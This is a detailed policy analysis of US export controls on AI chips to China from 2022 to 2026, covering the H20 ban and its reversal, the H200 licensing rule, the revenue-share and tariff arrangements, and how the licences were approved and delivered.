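# Selling AI chips to China: the case for a durable American lead and the case for denial

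## What American chip controls restrict and what they are for

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of AI chips, the processors used to build and run artificial intelligence models. Most people who argue about these limits agree that America should stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about how. One side holds that computing power is the scarce input. It argues that China cannot yet make enough good chips of its own, so each advanced American chip sold there narrows the gap, and that even a delay of months could matter. The other side holds that a lead depends on research, electricity and talent at home and on customers abroad. It argues that China should be able to buy American chips below the top tier, because closing the market gives Chinese competitors the revenue to grow. Policy has shifted between the two positions. In 2025 the Trump administration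 stopped sales of one Nvidia chip, the H20, then allowed them again, and in December it approved sales of the much faster H200.

### What an AI chip does

AI models work by multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for video games, does thousands in parallel. This made GPUs the standard hardware for AI (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). Nvidia dominates the market, partly because much AI software runs on its programming system, CUDA.

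Developers need AI chips for both training and inference. In training, the developer feeds a model text or images and gradually adjusts its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, often using many thousands of chips. Inference is the use of the finished model, and every answer uses computing power (compute). A popular chatbot or a large team of AI agents can keep whole data centres busy long after training ends. A shortage of chips can therefore limit both how good a country's best models are and how many people and agents can use them.

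An AI chip's performance depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic speed. The processor has to fetch a model's weights from memory again for each new piece of text it produces, and if this is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and mounted next to the processor, reduces the idle time, and a larger memory lets one chip hold more of a model. This bottleneck has worsened. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

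A chip with modest computing power and good memory can be weak for training and strong for inference. The standard example is the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that the H20 would run language models over 20 percent faster than the H100, the flagship chip that American rules kept out of China.

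### How a control works

American chip controls set a performance threshold. A company that wants to ship a chip above it to China must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the export rules. BIS reviews the application with other agencies.

The outcome of an export license application depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application against stated conditions and may still refuse. The policy also affects how many companies apply. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved chips of the H200's class from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it estimated in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that the change would bring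 100 more applications a year.

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule limited to goods shipped from the United States would miss many of them. The first Trump administration had this problem in 2019, according to a history of the controls in The Wire China, when suppliers kept selling to the Chinese technology company Huawei by arguing that their goods didn't ship from the United States. In 2020 officials turned to the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington claims authority over goods made anywhere with American technology. The chip controls rely on the same rule.

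BIS measures a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) define it this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions a second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The 2 in the formula is there because chipmakers usually count each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers multiplied, and the formula includes it because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits scores 4,800, the main threshold in the rules, and so does one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, its highest score counts. BIS disregards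 any speed gained from "sparsity", a technique of skipping zeros that doubles the speed listed on many datasheets.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, and 296 × 8 = 2,368. Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion at 8 bits with sparsity. Half of that is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

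| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 8 bits, without sparsity (trillion operations a second) | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 and more than three times the 4,800 threshold, but only a fifth more memory bandwidth than the H20. Because inference also depends on memory bandwidth, TPP understates the H20's inference performance. In its 2026 rule, BIS set ceilings on both TPP and memory bandwidth.

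TPP also measures a single chip, so it doesn't limit how many chips a buyer may link together, and enough slower chips can make up for much of what each one lacks. Discussing a proposal to sell China a cut-down version of a newer Nvidia chip, Saif Khan, who helped design the Biden administration's controls, told The Wire China that selling an unlimited number would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy."

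### The rules from 2022 to 2025

In August 2022 officials privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its two flagship AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. BIS published the general rule on October 7. It covered only chips that both had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, close copies of the restricted chips with slower connections, and sold them legally in China.

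BIS closed that route in October 2023. It dropped the connection-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under control. It also added a measure of performance density, TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many small chips. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 came under control at a density of 1.6, and one with a TPP of 1,600 at a density of 3.2. BIS offered a lighter procedure for chips in the lower band, in which the seller gave notice and waited 25 days for objections. It kept the presumption of denial for sales of the strongest chips to China, and extended the licence requirement to more countries through which chips might reach Chinese buyers.

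Nvidia designed the H20 to fall very close to these limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, and at that speed a chip is exempt from control only if its density is below 3.2, which requires an area of more than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia made the H20 from the same large piece of silicon as its top chips, according to Tom's Hardware, but Wccftech reports that only 78 of the H20's 144 processing blocks are active. The resulting processor was large and slow but had excellent memory, and it was legal to sell.

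Officials had argued for months about where to set the limit. According to one person who spoke to The Wire China, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but three other agencies and the White House refused. Later rules included BIS's December 2024 limits on China's access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies struggle to build their own competitive AI chips without it.

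In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which dealt mostly with countries other than China. The rule sorted the world into three groups, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Close allies faced almost no limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, stayed cut off. Every other country could buy the equivalent of up to 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, and its government could double that cap by signing an agreement with Washington. The rule's designers wanted to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and a few allied countries while letting ordinary commerce continue.

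Nvidia publicly attacked the rule, as did David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who said it hindered legitimate sales to the rest of the world. The Commerce Department announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, around the date it was due to take effect. The older controls on China stayed in place. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who had worked on the rule, told The Wire China that it involved a trade-off, because having more American chips abroad makes it more likely that some end up in China, but tighter limits may leave Chinese sellers more room in other markets.

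### What officials wanted from the controls

Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind it in a speech. The United States had long aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, an approach he called a "sliding scale". He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

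The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wrote the rules, gave a narrower purpose in 2023, saying it wanted to keep China from using AI to modernise its military. The uses it feared included automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, called the military rationale "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" in an interview with The Wire China. He argued that China's army will get the computing it needs whether or not the H20 chip is on sale, and that the real contest is over ordinary consumer and business uses of AI.

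Ball is probably right about small military projects, since a determined government can find a few thousand chips under almost any rules. But that does little to undermine Sullivan's version of the aim, because a lead across a whole economy depends on very large numbers of chips, which are much harder to obtain against a seller's wishes. The two aims also call for different evidence. China's weapons and military planning would help show whether the controls have hampered its army, while total compute and the quality of Chinese models would help show whether they have preserved a general lead.

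Under the second Trump administration, the aims of the controls shifted again. Officials began to trade controls for concessions. In May 2025 they restricted sales of chip-design software after China held back rare earths, and in July they lifted the restriction when some rare-earth shipments resumed. They also began to present sales as good for security. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its policy on the H200, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a press release that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

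### Denial and durable lead

The most restrictive position in this dispute is denial, the policy of keeping advanced AI chips from China as completely as enforcement allows. Oren Cass, chief economist at the think tank American Compass, defends it in Sullivan's terms, as a way to get the largest possible lead in total computing power. Cass reports that the American share of the world's AI compute has risen from 51 to 74 percent since October 2022 while China's has fallen from 33 to 14 percent, and takes this as proof that the strategy works. Effective controls could explain these changes, but so could the enormous sums that American companies spent on data centres in the same years, and the shares alone are not enough to separate the two causes.

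The policy at the other end, durable lead, is to stay ahead mainly by building faster at home and keeping world markets, with narrower limits on sales. Paul Triolo, who leads technology policy at a consulting firm, argues for a version of this policy in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. Triolo would bring back the sliding scale, with Washington restricting only the newest generations of chips and regularly raising the threshold as the technology advances. The H200, already a generation old when Trump approved it, would fall well below that threshold. Triolo wants the long-term effort to go into software, research and other fields where America is strong, with export controls as one tool among several.

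Few people want America to sell China every AI chip or none at all. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn", but that is an opponent's account of the company's lobbying. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has said that the highest-end chips must stay out of China but that America does not need to cut off everything.

The United States can control chip exports and invest at home at the same time. In the 2022 speech, Sullivan listed four parts of a single strategy: public investment in science and industry, including $52 billion for semiconductors; attracting foreign talent; protecting American technology; and working with allies. Many supporters of durable lead want the same laboratories and power plants as supporters of denial. They disagree about whether selling chips to China, alongside that investment, increases or reduces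 the American lead.

BIS has regulated sales of chipmaking tools under separate rules since 2023. A chip sold to China adds a fixed amount of compute and then ages, while a chipmaking machine can produce chips for years. One can therefore consistently favour selling the chips and withholding the machines, and anyone who hopes to keep China dependent on American chips has a particular reason to do so. The Trump administration did something close to this in the summer of 2025, when it reopened sales of the H20 and, in late August, tightened the licensing of equipment that Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel ship to their own subsidiaries in China. Triolo would loosen both kinds of control, arguing that the limits on tools have reduced American toolmakers' sales and given their Chinese rivals a protected market in which to improve.

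## The licensing decisions of 2025 and the arguments made for them

The second Trump administration's first big decision on AI chips for China was to tighten the controls. On April 9, 2025, officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to ship the H20 there, and five days later they said the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. According to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025), the government imposed it because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In May Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for supplies it had agreed to buy.

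### The H20 ban and its reversal

Before the ban most Chinese companies could buy the H20 freely, but Washington had restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that some buyers were building supercomputers anyway. It wrote that Tencent had put H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach of existing controls", as Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China, had warned about the chip in January. The case for the ban was that Nvidia had weakened the H20 but left it with fast memory and connections, which still made it useful in a supercomputer.

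The ban lasted three months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump on July 10, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the trade talks with China, said Washington would approve sales if Chinese companies "already have an equivalent chip", and suggested that they did. In remarks quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025), he argued that refusing licences in that case would only reduce Nvidia's sales and push customers towards other suppliers.

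Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in a CNBC interview that Quartz reported. He wanted America to keep "one step ahead of what they can build", so that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and their software. He called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. David Sacks called it "deprecated" and said it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

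Bessent's test allows America to sell a chip once China makes one as good, but Lutnick's plan requires the American chip to be better than anything China makes, or nobody will come to depend on it. Both arguments could hold if Huawei could match the H20 but not make enough chips to supply the market. Each H20 sold would then add to what China could produce by itself, which was the critics' complaint.

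Moolenaar made that complaint in a July 18 letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He wrote that the H20 should be compared with chips that China could make in quantity, and that ranking it against other American chips was "the wrong comparison". The head of BIS had told Congress in June that Huawei could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year. Moolenaar also asked what had changed since April. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that American companies and universities were waiting months for chips.

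Beijing didn't welcome the reversal either. Officials there discouraged companies from ordering the H20, and some Chinese leaders found Lutnick's talk of addiction insulting, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*.

### A share of the proceeds

On August 11 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its American rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chip sales in China. He said he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent and Huang had talked him down. "So we negotiated a little deal", he told reporters, according to the Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). He called the H20 obsolete. Nvidia said only that it followed the government's rules and that America shouldn't repeat its loss of leadership in 5G telecoms.

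The arrangement made public revenue another reason to sell. Bessent called it a "beta test" that other industries might follow. Asked whether the government was putting a price on national security, he said the H20 raised no security issue, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test* (2025). His answer is hard to reconcile with the government's decision in April to stop sales of the same chip over concerns about supercomputers.

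Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Associated Press that the fee amounted to an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. He also warned that charging it only when the government relaxes a control would give officials a financial reason to relax more of them. Krishnamoorthi said that "export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either". Their objection holds whether or not the H20 is dangerous, because Nvidia shouldn't need to pay to sell a harmless chip, and taking 15 percent of the price doesn't make a dangerous one safer.

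### From a weakened chip to an older one

At the same press conference, Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a less powerful version of Blackwell, the company's newest generation of chips. Newsio quoted him as saying, "Take 30% to 50% off of it". Nvidia had also made the H20 less powerful, but to fit a fixed limit. A limit of half the performance of the best American chip would rise whenever Nvidia released a better one.

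Nvidia wanted to sell China a reduced Blackwell chip called the B30A. On October 29, Trump said he would raise the chip with Xi Jinping when they met in Busan, South Korea, the next day, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025). His advisers talked him out of it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told him the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick also opposed the sales, according to Magzter's *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia's Push to Export AI Chips to China*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Lutnick had been among the loudest defenders of selling the H20, so even inside the administration the argument for keeping China dependent on American chips did not extend to the B30A.

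Trump said after the meeting, "We're not talking about the Blackwell", according to Reuters' *Nvidia's Blackwell Chip Not Discussed at Busan Summit* (2025). Three days later he told CBS, in a discussion of the most advanced chips, that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States", Reuters reported. Asked whether Nvidia would sell Blackwell chips in China, Huang told reporters "I hope so someday", according to Fortune (2025). He also said Nvidia had stopped seeking licences for China because "they don't want Nvidia to be there right now", according to TechInformed.

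On December 8, days after another meeting with Huang, Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. The government would take 25 percent, and AMD and Intel would get the same treatment. The deal excluded Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin. Trump also attacked the Biden administration for making companies build "degraded" products that he said nobody wanted. The H200 was the best chip of the previous generation, Hopper, and would be sold at full strength. Officials now justified the sale by the chip's age.

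The officials' reasoning became public mostly through unnamed sources. According to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), they considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it all of them to overwhelm Huawei. They settled on the H200, which would leave American customers about 18 months ahead. They had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system, and that Huawei could make a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Albergotti's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* (2025) reported that officials also intended new licences to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the best American chips.

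The Huawei assessment is the weakest part of this argument. CloudMatrix links hundreds of processors to compensate for their slowness, so matching an Nvidia system takes far more of China's scarce chips. Officials also expected output to rise more than tenfold from the 200,000 chips they had estimated for 2025. Huawei itself predicted that it wouldn't have a chip to match the H200 until late 2027, according to *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025).

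Critics reacted much more strongly than they had to the H20. Jake Sullivan, whose speech had called for the largest possible lead, called the decision "nuts" and said "we are literally handing away our advantage". Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, called it "possibly decisive in the AI race" because China already had engineers and electricity and lacked mainly the chips. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, told Albergotti that Huang was "nothing more than an arms dealer". In a statement quoted by Quartz, Nvidia called the decision a "thoughtful balance that is great for America."

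Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, criticized the lag itself in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* (2025). If Washington meant to release each chip after 18 months, he said, it would be discussing Blackwell sales within a few months and sales of an improved Blackwell soon after. He also expected the best American chip to go from five times better than China's best to about twenty times better in two years. If he is right, each 18-month-old American chip will be further ahead of anything Huawei makes than the one before it. In August, in a second letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar had proposed avoiding this by tying the limit to China's best chip instead of America's.

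The decision had defenders outside the government. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Albergotti quoted, saw it as a return to the sliding scale that Washington had used for decades. According to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), a think-tank commentary, the ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted", because Beijing would rather have its companies buy Chinese chips even when they are worse. Michael Horowitz, who opposed the sale, gave the Council what he thought was the best argument for it. He said that if the AI competition is a marathon lasting a generation, no single chip is critical and American companies may as well have the business.

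Phillips-Robins argued that the number of chips sold would matter more than which model was sold. A couple of hundred thousand H200s would help the companies that bought them but leave America's lead in computing power largely intact, while millions could upset it. The announcement gave no number, but White House officials told Albergotti that the volume would be too low to matter. If so, the risk would be small, but the case for the policy would also be weaker, since so few chips would do little to take customers from Huawei.

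Sacks soon had doubts too. "They're rejecting our chips", he said that Friday in an interview carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). He said part of the plan had been to take market share from Huawei, and he thought the Chinese government had realized this.

### What Washington got in return

In July Bessent gave another reason for selling the H20. He said the ban had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where the US and China held trade talks that spring. If so, it should be possible to identify what China gave in return.

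Washington most urgently wanted rare-earth magnets, which go into phones, electric cars and weapons. It also wanted large Chinese purchases of American goods, action against the ingredients of fentanyl and a settlement over TikTok, according to TechCentral. The magnets gave China great leverage. In early April, as the two countries raised tariffs on each other, China added seven rare earths to its export control list. After a truce in Geneva in May, Washington tried to stop Huawei from selling advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and restricted chip-design software, Fortune (2025) reported. China held back licences for rare earths and magnets, threatening production lines around the world, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*.

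The London talks in June produced a framework for undoing some of this. China's Commerce Ministry said that China would approve eligible export applications and that the United States would "lift a series of restrictive measures" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The H20 announcement followed in July, and Lutnick told CNBC that it was linked to the magnets.

The timing is consistent with the H20 being part of a bargain. Washington sent the April letter to Nvidia on the same day it raised tariffs on China to 125 percent. But in June Bessent told Congress that the London talks were not a "quid pro quo". Asked whether the government planned to ease chip controls, he said it had "done just the opposite", citing the H20 ban. Rhodium Group noted that officials first described the ban as a bargaining chip in July, when they were reversing it. Doshi said China hadn't asked for the H20 and had thanked Washington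 for an unprompted gesture. He is a critic of the policy, but China's behaviour supports his account. It told companies not to buy the chip, which would be odd if it had made concessions to get it. Allowing H20 sales may have helped to calm relations, or formed part of what Bessent called a "mosaic". The evidence of an exchange is stronger for chip-design software, which Washington released as rare-earth shipments resumed.

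The record for the H200 is clearer. China used rare earths as leverage again in the autumn, before the Busan meeting. According to the Wall Street Journal report, the American side went into that meeting ready to make other concessions in return for magnets. Trump left Blackwell out and came away with a truce. The H200 announcement came almost six weeks later, and Phillips-Robins could find nothing that China had given in return. Doshi said China's soybean purchases and mineral exports were already settled by then. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford forum on the 2026 summit, one contributor lists the H200 easing and China's suspension of rare-earth controls until November 2026 as steps each side took to reduce tensions. A private understanding could connect the two, but the public order of events suggests Washington got the truce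 first and released the chips afterwards.

Doshi argued that China bargained well by turning down the H20, because this made American companies so anxious to sell that they offered something better. Beijing, he argued, could now try the same with the H200 to get Blackwell. Sacks gave a simpler explanation, that China wants its own chip industry and is protecting Huawei. Both may be right. Two people familiar with Chinese thinking said in October that Beijing didn't want inferior chips and expected domestic companies to match the H20 soon, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). One of them said that buyers would still consider the B30A.

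### Whether to trade controls at all

For decades American officials mostly kept security controls out of trade talks. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote after the H20 reversal that China had been trying for more than 40 years to make such controls negotiable, and "they have finally succeeded." One argument for his view is that if retaliation gets a control lifted, China has a reason to retaliate against the next one. Zongyuan Zoe Liu argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* that Beijing had learned Washington would back down under pressure, which reduces the leverage of future controls. Rhodium Group pointed out a related problem with the sliding scale, which is that if Washington loosens its limits whenever Chinese chips improve, Beijing has one more reason to pay for better ones.

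The case for trading starts from the damage retaliation can do. A shortage of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks, while the benefit of withholding an H20 is uncertain and may take years to appear. Even Doshi said the administration retreated because the prospect of serious industrial disruption alarmed it. If the administration had refused to discuss any control in the spring of 2025, it would have had to accept that disruption or find something else to offer.

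This is a good argument for avoiding several disputes with China at once, but a weaker one for selling it AI chips. China's first rare-earth restrictions came during a dispute over tariffs, and it's unclear how much of the later pressure was due to the H20. Trump secured a truce in October without allowing Blackwell sales, so Washington didn't need the H200 sale to end that round of retaliation.

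Phillips-Robins suggested a compromise: because Nvidia still needed licences, the Commerce Department could approve a few chips at a time and wait for China to deliver something before approving more. The administration had already done this in the Gulf. In May 2025 Trump announced deals for millions of Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but the first approvals took six months and covered only 35,000 chips, reportedly in part because Lutnick was holding out for promised investment. The method works only if the buyer wants the chips badly, which was less certain in China because Beijing had shown little enthusiasm for the H20 and H200.

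Bargaining over export controls can also make it harder to work with allies. The machines for making advanced chips come largely from the Netherlands and Japan, and Washington had spent years persuading both to restrict sales to China. Inconsistent American policy makes it hard for such partners to plan, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). McGuire recalled that in the original negotiations allies had asked why they should withhold the machines if China could buy the finished chips. He said the United States had to restrict its own chips first, and that the H200 decision gave the allies reason to raise the same question again.

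## What happened to the H200 licences

Trump's announcement in December 2025 left most terms of H200 sales open. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the conditions on January 13, 2026, in a rule that took effect two days later. By May 11, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Reported deliveries to mainland China since then total only tens of thousands, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

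### Applying for a licence

To sell H200s to a Chinese company such as Tencent, Nvidia has to apply for a licence and show that the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Both limits are about a third above the H200's figures, which leaves room for AMD's comparable MI325X. BIS also restricted the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit these limits, as it designed the H20 to fit earlier ones.

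Nvidia must then certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order and that making the chips won't use factory capacity needed for equally good or better chips for Americans.

The rule also caps exports of each chip to China at 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States, measured in total TPP. The American total includes all shipments since the chip's launch, so a chip that has sold for years gets a large allowance. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that, according to the memo, Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

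The remaining conditions concern the buyer. Nvidia has to confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also confirm that no barred organisation will use them over a network. Tencent has to describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers. If it plans to rent out the chips, it must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

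Companies that rent out computing power must also agree not to share the weights of models trained on these chips with any user the licence doesn't name, unless BIS allows it. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which has published the weights of many of its models, from publishing the weights of any model trained on licensed H200s.

BIS reviews an application case by case if it includes all these certifications, and otherwise still applies a presumption of denial. Most of the certifications depend on what the buyer tells Nvidia. BIS promises to check them routinely, but Tang and Tran doubt that it can check much inside China, where buyers can move chips after import and shell companies can hide the real user.

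### The detour through America and the 25 percent

Even with a licence, Nvidia can't send the chips straight from the factory in Taiwan to China. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the new policy covers only exports from the United States, and shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. The chips must therefore enter the United States first, where an independent laboratory tests a sample from each batch to check that their speed and memory don't exceed what Nvidia declared. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale.

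Trump had promised the Treasury 25 percent of each sale, but the BIS rule contains no such fee. Instead, the administration introduced a tariff on imported chips, using the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). JD Supra explains that it did so under Section 232, a trade law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. Tang and Tran say the government sends the chips through an American laboratory so that the 25 percent tariff applies to them.

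This arrangement avoids the main legal objection to the earlier 15 percent fee on H20 sales, which was that the fee was an unconstitutional export tax. The export control law of 2018 also bars the government from charging to consider a licence application. A tariff on a chip arriving from Taiwan is formally neither an export tax nor a licence fee, but the practical difference is small, because the chip enters the country only to be re-exported and Nvidia pays only because it wants to sell in China. A court could reasonably base its decision on either the tariff's form or its substance. Nvidia would have the most obvious grounds to sue, but it had lobbied for the sales.

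### Chips approved and chips delivered

Most of what is known about the licences comes from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China. The approved total comes from a BIS summary dated May 11 and covers 21 applications (J News Network, *House panel releases records*, 2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, the search company Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of May 11 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026).

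Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told CNBC that BIS had approved about one in four and so wasn't approving everything "willy nilly". But the volume cap would probably have produced a similar result even if BIS had trusted every buyer. If the cap allowed about a million H200s, BIS couldn't have approved anything close to 3.4 million chips.

Deliveries began much later than approvals. In mid-May, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that about ten companies had clearance and none had received a chip. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that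 he was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August. Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

Nvidia's accounts show the same slow start. In late August its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Data-centre revenue that quarter was $89 billion, so H200 sales to China were less than $890 million. Nvidia expected no data-centre revenue from China in the following quarter, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no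 data-centre revenue* (2026). It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation there that quarter, which ended on October 25. This was about 2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the 25 percent tariff would have raised about $600 million.

Kress, who had become interim chief executive, announced these sales on November 17 and said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips to China. She gave no reason for the halt and didn't say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

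Nvidia didn't say how many chips the $2.4 billion paid for, but Chinese prices allow a rough estimate. In autumn 2025, a server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan in China, or a little under $40,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 70,000 chips. Large customers probably paid less, so the number could be higher, but the estimate is consistent with reports of several companies with about 10,000 chips each.

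Many more chips got only as far as Hong Kong. About 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia can't have booked most of them as sales, because $2.4 billion across 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each. They may largely be the same chips as the roughly 500,000 Nvidia was reportedly holding in August, most of which it had made for Chinese customers.

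### Beijing's own licensing system

The Chinese government was the main obstacle to delivery. In January, as BIS was easing its policy, Chinese customs officers told import agents that H200s could not enter the country. Officials told technology companies to buy them only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to a Reuters report summarised in Particle News' *US approves conditional Nvidia H200 sales to China as Beijing curbs imports*. People familiar with the instructions described them as a temporary ban that might change. By then, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, nearly three times what Nvidia had in stock.

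Beijing later replaced the ban with case-by-case approval by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. A sale therefore needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments, and China's has been harder to get. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing sometimes approved a purchase only if the buyer also took Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30.

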